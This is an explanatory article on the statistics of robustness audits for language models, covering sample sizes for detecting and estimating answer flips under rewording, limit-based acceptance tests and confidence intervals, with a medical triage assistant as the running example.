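# How Many Perturbed Inputs a Robustness Audit Needs: Sample-Size Bounds for Detecting Unstable Model Outputs

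## What a robustness audit measures

A robustness audit tests whether a model's output stays the same when its input changes in a way that should make no difference. The evaluator takes one input, produces altered versions of it, runs the model on every version and compares the answers. Large language models often answer two wordings of the same question differently. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that read images, MedGemma 4B answered yes when asked whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax and no when asked about evidence of a collapsed lung, which is the same condition.

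One contradiction of this kind proves that the model can change its answer, but does not show how often it does. Ten rewordings without a contradiction do not rule out one on the eleventh. The number of altered inputs an auditor needs depends on the claim she wants to make about the model.

### A triage assistant and one patient

Suppose an assistant built on a language model helps with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. It reads a short description of a patient (a vignette) and answers yes or no to whether the patient needs to see a clinician in person. One vignette describes a 59-year-old woman with chest pain and lists her pulse, blood pressure and medications, and the assistant answers yes. An auditor then rewrites the vignette in a more anxious tone, or changes the patient's sex to male, but keeps the symptoms and measurements the same.

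Evaluators have run audits of this form on real models. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and five language models whether a patient could manage at home, whether the patient needed an in-person visit, and whether the patient needed a test or referral. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the description more colourful, or added hedging and worry. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) filled a fixed template with data from hospital records and asked five models to rate each case on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-step urgency scale. They then changed the patient's gender and first name but kept the complaint, vital signs, history and medications.

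This kind of audit assumes that the change to the input should not affect the output. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) distinguishes label-preserving changes, such as a paraphrase, from label-changing ones, such as a negation. If an auditor replaces "has chest pain" with "denies chest pain", she should want the answer to change. Changing a patient's gender is less clear-cut because some conditions occur in only one sex. Young and Matthews left 22 vignettes about such conditions without a gender-swapped version.

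As a check, Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the rewrite. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell by 14.2. The check is useful, but Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete, because two descriptions can lead to the same yes or no without being clinically equivalent.

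Automatic rewriting makes the problem worse. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, generated 2,000 rewordings of 200 medical questions and kept 1,761 after checks by language models and a clinician, discarding about one in eight. A larger sample does not remove this error. If 5% of the rewordings change the clinical picture and the assistant correctly changes its answers, the audit still counts those changes as instability.

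### The flip rate and the terms around it

The original vignette is the base input, x, and the model's answer to it is M(x). A counterfactual, x′, is a version of the vignette with only one detail or only the wording changed. A flip is a counterfactual for which the model's answer differs from M(x).

To speak of how often flips occur, the auditor needs a rule for producing counterfactuals at random. This rule is the perturbation distribution. It may be a simple list, for example 500 male first names with an equal chance for each. It may also be a procedure that nobody can write out as a list: *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) describes an instruction to swap the gender in a text and make no other changes, and a language model that follows such an instruction with some randomness can return many different texts. Once the rule is in place, the flip rate is

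p = P(M(x′) ≠ M(x)),

the probability that a counterfactual drawn by that rule produces a flip. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, define the influence of one part of a prompt in exactly this way, and they stress that the quantity is relative to the protocol. A different rule gives a different p for the same patient and the same model. In the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B lost more accuracy when the tone changed than when the gender did, so an auditor who samples only gender swaps would get too favourable a picture of how that model copes with rewording.

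Nobody can run the model on every possible rewording, so the auditor draws n counterfactuals, counts the flips and divides by n. Twelve flips in 100 draws give an estimate of 0.12. The estimate is right on average, but in any single audit it can be too high or too low by chance.

Most of the mathematics requires the auditor to draw counterfactuals independently, producing each by the same rule without regard to the ones she already has. Audits often don't meet this requirement. For example, Alkaeed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write one rewording of each of ten fixed types and regenerate any that was too similar to another. This gives good variety, but the ten rewordings are not independent draws from one distribution.

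Two numbers describe how good the estimate has to be. The margin, ε, is the largest acceptable gap between the estimated flip rate and the true one. The error probability, δ, is the chance, over the random draw of counterfactuals, that the audit's statement is wrong. An audit that promises to land within the margin must satisfy

P(|estimate − p| > ε) ≤ δ.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) sets the same kind of requirement for benchmark scores over different prompt wordings, proposing ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, and then looks for the smallest number of wordings that meets it. An auditor can instead prove that a number is sufficient by using a concentration inequality, a theorem that bounds how likely a sample average is to lie far from the true average. She can solve it for n before running the model.

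The error probability covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample of perturbed inputs. It doesn't account for a poorly chosen perturbation distribution or for randomness in the model itself. When Young and Matthews sent the same 500 vignettes to Gemini-3-Flash twice, using the setting that is supposed to make answers repeatable, 0.4% of the answers changed.

### Four meanings of "unstable"

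The flip rate is one of several things people mean when they call a model unstable. Alkaeed and colleagues report it for each question as the share of verified rewordings on which the model's choice differs from its choice on the original.

Other audits examine the probability or score that many models attach to each option. A model is unstable in this sense if the score has a high variance across counterfactuals. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, put the names of controversial public figures into the same sentences and computed the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the resulting toxicity and sentiment scores.

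Pairwise disagreement is the probability that the model gives different answers to two independently drawn counterfactuals. It does not use the base input. If a share q of all counterfactuals gets a yes and the rest get a no, this probability is 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of the answers when yes counts as 1 and no as 0. It reaches its maximum of one half when the answers split evenly.

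Under the strictest definition, used in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, a robust model gives the correct label on every valid perturbed input, so a single failure violates the requirement, however rare it is. Evaluators can only check the inputs they have, which makes their figures hard to compare. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), between 15% and 30% of multiple-choice questions, averaged over models, received more than one answer across the original wording and five paraphrases. Extending the set to fifty paraphrases per question could only have left that share unchanged or raised it, even though the models would be no worse.

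Two cases show how much these meanings can differ. Suppose first that the triage assistant says yes whenever it puts the probability of yes above 0.5. On the base vignette the probability is 0.48, so it says no. For 98% of the counterfactuals the probability is 0.56 and it says yes, and for the remaining 2% the probability stays at 0.48. The flip rate is 0.98 even though the assistant gives nearly every wording the same answer, because the original vignette is one of the few exceptions. The auditor has found that this patient got an unrepresentative answer, which matters a great deal to the patient but doesn't make the assistant erratic.

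Unrepresentative base answers can be common. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared the grade on each original question with the most common grade over its paraphrases. For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the two grades differed on 23.12% of questions. Majority-vote accuracy still equalled accuracy on the original wordings because gains and losses cancelled. The comparison doesn't show how lopsided each vote was, so we can't tell from it how many of these questions had a flip rate near 1.

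In the other case, no answer changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probability of yes that falls from 0.95 to 0.85. If this happens to the triage assistant on half of the counterfactuals and the other half stay at 0.95, the assistant still says yes every time. The flip rate is 0, although the assistant's confidence fell by ten percentage points on half of the counterfactuals.

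| Measure | Base answer is the odd one out | Probability moves, answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.98 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the probability | 0.011 | 0.05 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.039 | 0 |
| Does any counterfactual flip? | Yes | No |

The flip rate and the spread of the probability rank the two cases in opposite order, and neither measure is better in general. Whether the drop to 0.85 matters depends on how the hospital uses the probability. If it fast-tracks only patients above 0.9, the drop is a flip. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that small changes in score can cause many flips. In their data, the toxicity score had a standard deviation of only about 0.02 within a sentence, but replacing a pronoun with a name changed the set of comments above the toxicity threshold by roughly 10% to 40%, depending on the threshold.

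Variance can also miss a shift that affects every counterfactual equally. If every counterfactual's confidence dropped to 0.85, the variance among them would be zero, and the drop would show up only in a comparison with the base input. Alkaeed and colleagues measure this change separately, as the average absolute change in confidence, and find it only weakly associated with changes in the answer.

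### Three questions that need different sample sizes

An auditor who has chosen to measure the flip rate may still want to know different things about it. She may only want to know whether the assistant's answer ever flips. One flip shows that it does, but finding none doesn't rule flips out, because a small sample can easily miss a rare one. She therefore has to decide the lowest flip rate she wants to be able to detect.

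A hospital deciding whether to use the assistant is more likely to ask whether the flip rate exceeds some limit. Young and Matthews set a limit of 5% before running their models, reasoning that lower rates could be random variation. All five models exceeded it, from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. These are averages over 9,346 patients with one counterfactual each, so they do not give any particular patient's flip rate. The number of draws needed depends on how far the rate is from the limit. A few dozen would usually show that a rate of 43.8% is above 5%, whereas a rate of 5.5% is hard to tell from 5% even with hundreds.

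An auditor may instead want to estimate the flip rate itself, to publish it or compare it with the rate for next year's model. The number of draws needed then depends on the margin of error rather than on a limit the rate must meet. An estimate accurate to within 0.01 takes far more draws than one accurate to within 0.1.

The number of samples an audit needs therefore depends on what the auditor wants to learn and which errors she will accept. To look for any flip at all, she must choose the smallest p worth detecting and the chance δ she accepts of missing it. To test p against a limit, she must choose the limit, a value of p beyond it that she wants to detect, and the error probabilities she will tolerate. To estimate p, she must choose ε and δ. If she leaves any of these values unspecified, she can justify almost any sample size.

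Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use three counterfactuals per factor by default. They aim to reward models for honestly reporting what influenced an answer, and they argue that a small sample can be enough for that, while precise measurement may require more. With three draws, the estimated flip rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For the woman with chest pain, no flips in three draws is the most likely result whether her true flip rate is 5% or 20%.

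## How many samples it takes to see a flip

If the triage assistant's flip rate on the chest-pain vignette is 5%, each counterfactual leaves the answer unchanged with probability 0.95. Three independent counterfactuals all do so with probability 0.95³, or 0.86. For n independent draws, the chance of seeing no flip is

(1 − p)^n.

An auditor who wants at most a probability δ of missing a flip rate of p therefore needs (1 − p)^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

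n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is roughly ln(1/δ)/p. This approximation is always slightly too large, so it is safe to use. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is very close to 3, so the auditor can divide 3 by the flip rate she wants to detect.

| Flip rate to detect | Draws needed, δ = 0.05 | Approximation, δ = 0.05 | Draws needed, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 44 |
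| 5% | 59 | 60 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,996 | 4,603 |

Making the target flip rate ten times smaller takes about ten times as many draws, so random sampling becomes impractical for very rare flips. Making the error probability five times smaller takes only about 50% more draws, so an auditor can make several claims at once without many extra draws for each. Suppose she tests ten patients and wants a 95% chance of missing none whose flip rate is 5% or more. She can divide the error probability by ten and use δ = 0.005 for each patient, which raises the number of draws per patient from 59 to 104. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives these figures and uses the same formula to check whether a document search has left out relevant documents.

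Short tests miss many failures in practice. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each. Of these, 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe responses, but 790 of those 4,923 produced at least one in a separate test with 150 responses per prompt. The variation came from the model's own randomness rather than from rewording the prompts, but the arithmetic is the same. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of producing no failures in five runs. With 150 runs, even a prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once.

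The overall share of unsafe responses hardly changed between the two runs (7.50% and 7.54%). Five responses per prompt were enough to measure the average over thousands of prompts, but not to show which prompts were safe. The count of 790 is uncertain because an automated judge labelled the responses. It agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200, and one wrong label among a prompt's 150 responses is enough to add that prompt to the count.

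### What an audit without flips establishes

Auditors often choose n first, for reasons of cost, and then have to interpret the result. If no answer flipped, the same formula gives the highest flip rate that would still have produced such a result with probability δ. Solving (1 − p)^n = δ for p gives

upper limit = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If n draws produce no flips, the upper bound on the flip rate at δ = 0.05 is approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 20 draws, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 13.9%. Seeing no flips in 20 draws is therefore compatible with a flip rate of 14%, since a model with that rate produces this result about 5% of the time. A model with a flip rate of 5% produces it 36% of the time.

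The rule of three came into general use through medicine, where doctors needed to interpret series of patients without complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, attribute it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no complications in more than 30 patients.

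Below 30 draws, the approximation is noticeably too high. With ten draws it gives 30% where the exact limit is 26%, and with three draws it gives 100% where the exact limit is 63%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the exact form because pilot studies enrol few patients. The exact limit is easy to calculate, so auditors have no reason to use the approximation.

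The 95% describes the procedure. Whatever the true flip rate is, at most 5% of audits that compute limits this way will produce a limit below it. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the flip rate is below 14%. To say how probable different flip rates are after the audit, an auditor needs a prior, a statement of how probable they were beforehand. Winkler and colleagues show that the choice of prior matters a great deal when the count is zero. If every flip rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the 95% limit after 20 draws is 13.3%, almost the same as the limit computed without a prior. Other priors that statisticians also regard as neutral put more weight near 0 and 1, and these can push the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

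A prior based on real knowledge can lower the upper limit. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the rate of serious reactions, twelve times the 0.15% rate of the agent it replaced. With a prior centred on the old agent's rate, the limit falls to 0.11%. An auditor who tested last year's version of the triage assistant could reason in the same way, but she would have to defend the assumption that the new version resembles the old one, since an update can change a model's behaviour enough to make last year's figure a poor guide.

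The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the flip rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that it describes a worst case, and that the most plausible rate is much nearer zero. They propose 2/(5n) as a best guess after n trials without an event, which gives 2% for 20 draws. If an auditor compares a model that had no flips in 20 draws with one that had 5 in 100, the first model's 14% limit shouldn't be set against the second's observed 5%. That would compare a worst case with an average and make the first model look worse than the evidence warrants.

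### Why random draws alone cannot do better

The number of draws in the table is a minimum for any method that uses only whether randomly drawn counterfactuals flip the answer. Suppose one assistant never changes its answer on the chest-pain vignette and a second changes it at rate p. After n draws, the auditor always has n unchanged answers from the first assistant, and she has the same record from the second with probability (1 − p)^n. She can't tell from that record which assistant produced it, so if her method always passes the first, it must also pass the second with at least that probability. She can bring the probability below δ only by drawing more counterfactuals.

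She could allow a perfectly stable assistant to fail with probability β. The condition then becomes (1 − β)(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, which is slightly easier to satisfy. With β, δ and the flip rate all at 5%, she would wrongly fail one stable assistant in twenty, and the minimum number of draws would fall only from 59 to 58.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a related result for a finite list, in which the auditor may use the results so far to decide what to test next and when to stop. To rule out m or more flips in a list of N items, she must test at least (1 − β − δ)N/m items on average when there are no flips. Suppose she wants to rule out that five or more of 500 male first names (1%) change the assistant's answer. With β and δ at 5%, the theorem gives a minimum average of 90 names. Testing 225 names at random, without repeats, is enough. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of tests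 needed grows with N/m, but in this example 225 is about two and a half times the theorem's minimum. The 225 is lower than the 299 in the table because the auditor never tests the same name twice.

These arguments don't apply to a method that has other information about where flips are likely. In the study by Broadwater and Broadwater, a classifier trained on the results of the five-run test ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the failures that later appeared, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. Testing the top-ranked prompts first finds failures faster, but only if the failures follow a pattern the classifier can learn. The share of failures among the selected prompts also no longer estimates the overall rate.

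### Testing the flip rate against a limit

A hospital may be willing to tolerate a few flips. If it insists on none in 59 draws, it will rarely accept an assistant with a flip rate of 5%, but it will also reject an assistant with a flip rate of 1% about 45% of the time. It can avoid this by drawing more counterfactuals and accepting the assistant if at most c of them flip. The probability of acceptance is then the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c flips:

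P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), for k from 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n draws flip.

Manufacturers use the same test to decide whether to accept a batch of components from a sample, as *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains. *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, from the US standards institute NIST, says that the supplier wants goods of an agreed acceptable quality to have a high chance of being accepted, while the buyer sets a second, worse level of quality and wants protection against accepting goods at that level. An audit also needs two levels. Suppose the hospital regards a flip rate of 1% as acceptable and 5% as unacceptable, and wants at most a 5% chance of a wrong decision in either case.

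For each number of permitted flips, the auditor can find the smallest sample size n that gives an assistant with a 5% flip rate at most a 5% chance of passing. She then checks how often the same rule would reject an assistant with a 1% flip rate.

| Flips permitted (c) | Smallest n | Chance of rejecting a 1% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 44.7% |
| 1 | 93 | 23.8% |
| 2 | 124 | 12.8% |
| 3 | 153 | 6.9% |
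| 4 | 181 | 3.6% |

The first rule that meets both requirements uses 181 draws and accepts an assistant that flips four times or fewer. If the assistant's flip rate is 5%, the rule accepts it 4.9% of the time. With 180 draws, it would do so 5.07% of the time, just over the limit.

The test guarantees little about assistants whose flip rates fall between the two levels. An assistant passes 70% of the time if its flip rate is 2%, 37% if it is 3%, and 15% if it is 4%. An unacceptable level of 5% is therefore too high for a hospital that would be unhappy to accept a rate of 3%.

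Passing and failing also support different claims. If the assistant passes, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that its flip rate is below 5%. If it fails with five flips, she can state that the rate is above 1%, since an assistant with a 1% flip rate would produce five or more flips only 3.6% of the time. She can't state that the rate is above 5%, because five flips in 181 draws is an observed rate of only 2.8%. To show that with 95% confidence, she would need at least 15 flips. With 5 to 14 flips, the audit doesn't establish whether the rate is above or below 5%.

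If an audit names only one limit, such as the 5% that Young and Matthews used for gender swaps, the auditor must still decide whether a model passes or fails by default. It can pass unless the samples show that its flip rate is above the limit, or fail unless they show that the rate is below it.

The distance between the acceptable and the unacceptable rate largely determines the cost. Telling 1% from 10%, with both errors still at most 5%, takes only 61 draws with two flips permitted. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 1,570 draws with 22 permitted. If p₀ is the acceptable rate and p₁ the unacceptable one, a standard approximation based on the normal distribution is

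n ≈ [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where 1.645 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. When the two rates are close together, halving the gap hardly changes the top of the fraction, so it roughly quadruples n. By this formula, telling 5% from 6% takes about 5,600 draws, and telling 5% from 5.5% takes about 21,500. For small samples the approximation can be too low. It gives 171 for the hospital's test of 1% against 5%, ten fewer than the exact calculation, so the auditor should use it to find a starting value and then check the binomial sums.

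She must fix n and c before she sees any results. Suppose the assistant flips five times in 181 draws, one more than the test allows, but a test with 208 draws would have allowed five. If she adds 27 draws and accepts the assistant when none of them flips, a model with a 5% flip rate gets a second chance to pass, and its probability of acceptance rises from 4.9% to 6.4%. Stopping at the fifth flip is fine because the assistant has already failed, but a rule that lets her extend the audit or accept early needs its own calculation. She also needs a fresh sample if the developer changes the assistant in response to the counterfactuals. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about document searches, where results that helped to design a system can't also be used to certify it.

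## How many samples it takes to estimate the flip rate

An auditor who wants to estimate the flip rate, rather than test it against a limit, has to choose the number of draws, n, before she knows the rate. She therefore needs an n that keeps the estimate within ε of the true rate, whatever that rate is.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding published a guarantee of this kind in 1963. It applies to n independent outcomes that lie between 0 and 1 and have the same mean p. In an audit, each outcome is 1 if the answer flips and 0 if it doesn't, and the average of the outcomes is the observed flip rate, p̂. The inequality is

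P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side doesn't contain p, so the auditor can calculate it in advance. Requiring it to be at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

*Hoeffding's Inequality* (Scott and Zimmer, 2014) proves the result from Markov's inequality, which is much simpler. If a quantity is never negative, the chance that it reaches t is at most its average divided by t. For example, if patients wait ten minutes on average, at most one in ten can wait 100 minutes or more.

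The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the error, e^(sn(p̂ − p)), where s is any positive number. This exponential is at least e^(snε) exactly when the estimate is too high by ε or more, so

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) × E[e^(sn(p̂ − p))],

where E stands for the average over all possible samples. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, one for each draw. Because the draws are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and the auditor only has to bound a single factor, E[e^(s(X − p))], where X is the outcome of one draw.

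By Hoeffding's lemma, each factor is at most e^(s²/8). The exponential curve bends upwards, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the line joining its endpoints. Therefore, among all variables between 0 and 1 with mean p, the one that takes only the values 0 and 1 makes the factor largest. The logarithm of this largest factor is zero at s = 0, and so is its first derivative. Its second derivative at any s is the variance of some variable that takes only the values 0 and 1, which is at most 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, the logarithm is then at most s²/8.

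Multiplying the n factors gives a bound of e^(−snε + ns²/8) for every positive s. The bound is tightest at s = 4ε, where the exponent equals −2nε². The same argument covers estimates that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives 2e^(−2nε²).

| Margin ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 300 | 415 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,199 | 1,659 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 7,490 | 10,368 |
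| 0.01 | 18,445 | 29,958 | 41,471 |

The required number of draws is inversely proportional to the square of the margin ε. Halving the margin from 0.10 to 0.05 quadruples the number of draws, and reducing it from 0.10 to 0.01 multiplies the number by a hundred. The error probability δ has a smaller effect because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. At a margin of 0.05, each tenfold reduction in δ adds about 460 draws. Lior and colleagues proposed a margin of 0.01 and an error probability of 0.1 for benchmark scores, and the formula gives 14,979 draws for those values.

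Hoeffding's inequality comes from applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of the error, so n grows only with log(1/δ), and a small δ requires few extra samples. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared error instead gives Chebyshev's inequality, under which n grows in proportion to 1/δ. For ε = δ = 0.01, Chan (2020) calculates about 26,500 draws by Hoeffding's inequality and 1,000,000 by Chebyshev's. The Chebyshev figure assumes a standard deviation of 1, but the standard deviation of flips is at most 0.5. With that value, Chebyshev's inequality gives 250,000 draws, still more than nine times as many as Hoeffding's.

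As in the search for any flip, the auditor can cover ten patients at once by setting δ = 0.005 for each. At a margin of 0.05, this raises the number of draws per patient from 738 to 1,199. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, divide δ in the same way among the features of a single case. They perturb the case or the model many times and record how often each feature still pushes the prediction in its original direction. In a demonstration on synthetic data, they use 150 perturbations, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 11 percentage points for one feature at δ = 0.05, or 13 points for three features together. They add that the guarantee requires independent perturbations, and that the formula is only a rough guide without them.

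The inequality also applies to audits that measure something other than flips. According to the lecture notes *Concentration of Measure*, Herman Chernoff derived the corresponding bound for outcomes of either 0 or 1, and Hoeffding extended it to outcomes anywhere in a fixed interval. An auditor can therefore use the same table when recording how far the assistant's probability of answering yes moves, as a number from 0 to 1.

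### Fewer draws for a low flip rate

Hoeffding's lemma replaces the variance of a flip, p(1 − p), with its largest possible value, 1/4, which occurs only at a flip rate of 50%. At a flip rate of 5%, the variance is 0.0475, less than a fifth as large, but the formula still requires 738 draws for a margin of 0.05. With that many draws, the standard deviation of the estimate is only 0.8 percentage points. The auditor was prepared to accept a 5% chance of an error larger than five points, but the actual chance is below one in a million.

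A bound that keeps p in the formula wastes less. Kakade, in *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds*, gives the Chernoff bound in its relative-entropy form:

P(p̂ ≥ p + ε) ≤ e^(−n·KL(p + ε ‖ p)),

where

KL(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The relative entropy KL(a ‖ b) measures how strongly each draw counts against a true rate of b when the observed rate is a. It is zero when a equals b and grows as they move apart. A matching bound with p − ε in place of p + ε covers estimates that are too low. The relative entropy is at least 2ε², so this bound is never worse than Hoeffding's, and Kakade points out that it is much sharper when the mean is close to zero. For p = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the relative entropy is 0.0207, while 2ε² is 0.005. If the auditor allows a δ/2 chance of error in each direction, the audit needs 179 draws.

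Textbooks on surveys usually give a third formula, which comes from the central limit theorem. The average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a normal distribution, here with mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so for δ = 0.05

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / ε².

The three methods give these numbers for a margin of 0.05 and δ = 0.05:

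| True flip rate | Hoeffding | Relative-entropy Chernoff | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 738 | 737 | 385 |
| 20% | 738 | 500 | 246 |
| 10% | 738 | 302 | 139 |
| 5% | 738 | 179 | 73 |

The first two columns are proven bounds and the last is an approximation, but the approximation works well for planning an audit. If the flip rate is 50%, an estimate from 385 draws is off by more than five points about 5.3% of the time, slightly more often than intended, and an estimate from 400 draws is off by that much 4.0% of the time. If the flip rate is 5%, an estimate from 73 draws is off by more than five points 2.9% of the time. All of these errors are overestimates, because an estimate can't be more than five points below 5%.

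Even at a flip rate of 50%, where Hoeffding's assumption about the variance is correct, the proven bounds require almost twice as many draws as the audit needs. With all 738 draws, the auditor's estimate is off by more than five percentage points only about 0.7% of the time. The bounds are too high because they rely on Markov's inequality, which overstates the chance of a large error even with the best choice of s. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, reports that nobody improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added missing factors to two of them.

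Both of the formulas that need fewer samples require a value for p, the rate the auditor is trying to estimate. She can use 50%, the worst case, and accept the larger sample size. If she has good reason to expect a lower rate, perhaps from an earlier audit, she can plan for the highest rate she thinks plausible. If she draws 73 counterfactuals because she expects a rate of 5%, but the true rate is 20%, her margin of error is about nine percentage points instead of five. Bernstein-type bounds use the variance of the outcomes, which she can estimate from the sample.

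A low flip rate also requires a smaller margin. An estimate of 5% with a margin of five points only places the rate between zero and 10%, which may be too vague to publish. Getting within one point of a 5% rate takes about 1,825 draws by the normal formula and 18,445 by Hoeffding's inequality, so a low flip rate may still require a large audit.

### Intervals for an observed count

If an audit finds, for example, five flips in 100 draws, the auditor can report an interval of flip rates compatible with that count. Hoeffding's inequality gives her 5% plus or minus 13.6 percentage points, and she can cut off the part below zero. She can also use the relative-entropy bound without knowing p, by keeping every flip rate q for which e^(−100·KL(0.05 ‖ q)) is at least 0.025.

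The number of flips follows a binomial distribution, so the auditor can calculate its probabilities exactly instead of using bounds. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson described the resulting interval in 1934. For k flips in n draws, the lower limit is the flip rate at which the probability of k or more flips is δ/2, and the upper limit is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer flips is δ/2. With δ = 0.05, the interval contains the true flip rate in at least 95% of audits, whatever that rate is.

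The normal interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where the square root is the standard deviation estimated from the observed rate p̂. In 1927, Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval based on the same normal approximation. It contains every flip rate p for which p̂ is within 1.96 standard deviations of p, with the standard deviation calculated from p itself. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives limits that always lie between 0 and 1.

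A Bayesian interval starts from a prior. If the auditor treats every flip rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before sampling, her beliefs about the flip rate after k flips in n draws follow a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. She cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end and reports the remaining interval, which contains the flip rate with 95% probability, given the prior.

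| Method | 95% interval for 5 flips in 100 | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 18.58% | 18.6 |
| Relative-entropy Chernoff | 1.12% to 13.15% | 12.0 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.64% to 11.28% | 9.6 |
| Wilson | 2.15% to 11.18% | 9.0 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.21% to 11.18% | 9.0 |
| Normal approximation | 0.73% to 9.27% | 8.5 |

Hoeffding's interval is almost twice as wide as the exact one, so an auditor who used the inequality to choose n has no reason to use it again to report the result. The normal interval is the narrowest, but it leaves out flip rates that the data don't rule out, such as 10%. An assistant with that flip rate would produce five or fewer flips in 100 draws 5.8% of the time. The other intervals include 10% because they extend further above the observed rate than below it.

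### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods by simulation. They criticize the normal interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and which they describe as the usual choice when evaluators of language models report uncertainty at all. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy uniformly from 0 to 1. For each accuracy they generated 200 datasets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all. They computed intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy. They repeated this five times with different random seeds, and the results hardly changed.

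With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed data, also contained it less often than intended. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to the intended rate at all four sample sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson's interval or the Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code with standard software.

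The arithmetic is the same for flips as for correct answers, but the average of 92.5% is too favourable for a robustness audit. Half of the simulated accuracies lie between 25% and 75%, where the normal approximation works well, but an auditor usually hopes for a flip rate near zero, where it works poorly. In exact binomial calculations with 100 draws, the 95% normal interval contains a true flip rate of 5% in 88% of audits and a true rate of 1% in 63%.

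At a flip rate of 1%, the recommended intervals contain the true rate much more often, but some still fall short of 95%. With 100 draws, Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval each contain it in 92% of audits, and the Clopper–Pearson interval does so in 98%. The first two are accurate on average over many possible flip rates but can fall below 95% at a particular one. An auditor who promises a hospital that her error probability is at most 5%, whatever the assistant's flip rate, should use the Clopper–Pearson interval even though it is wider.

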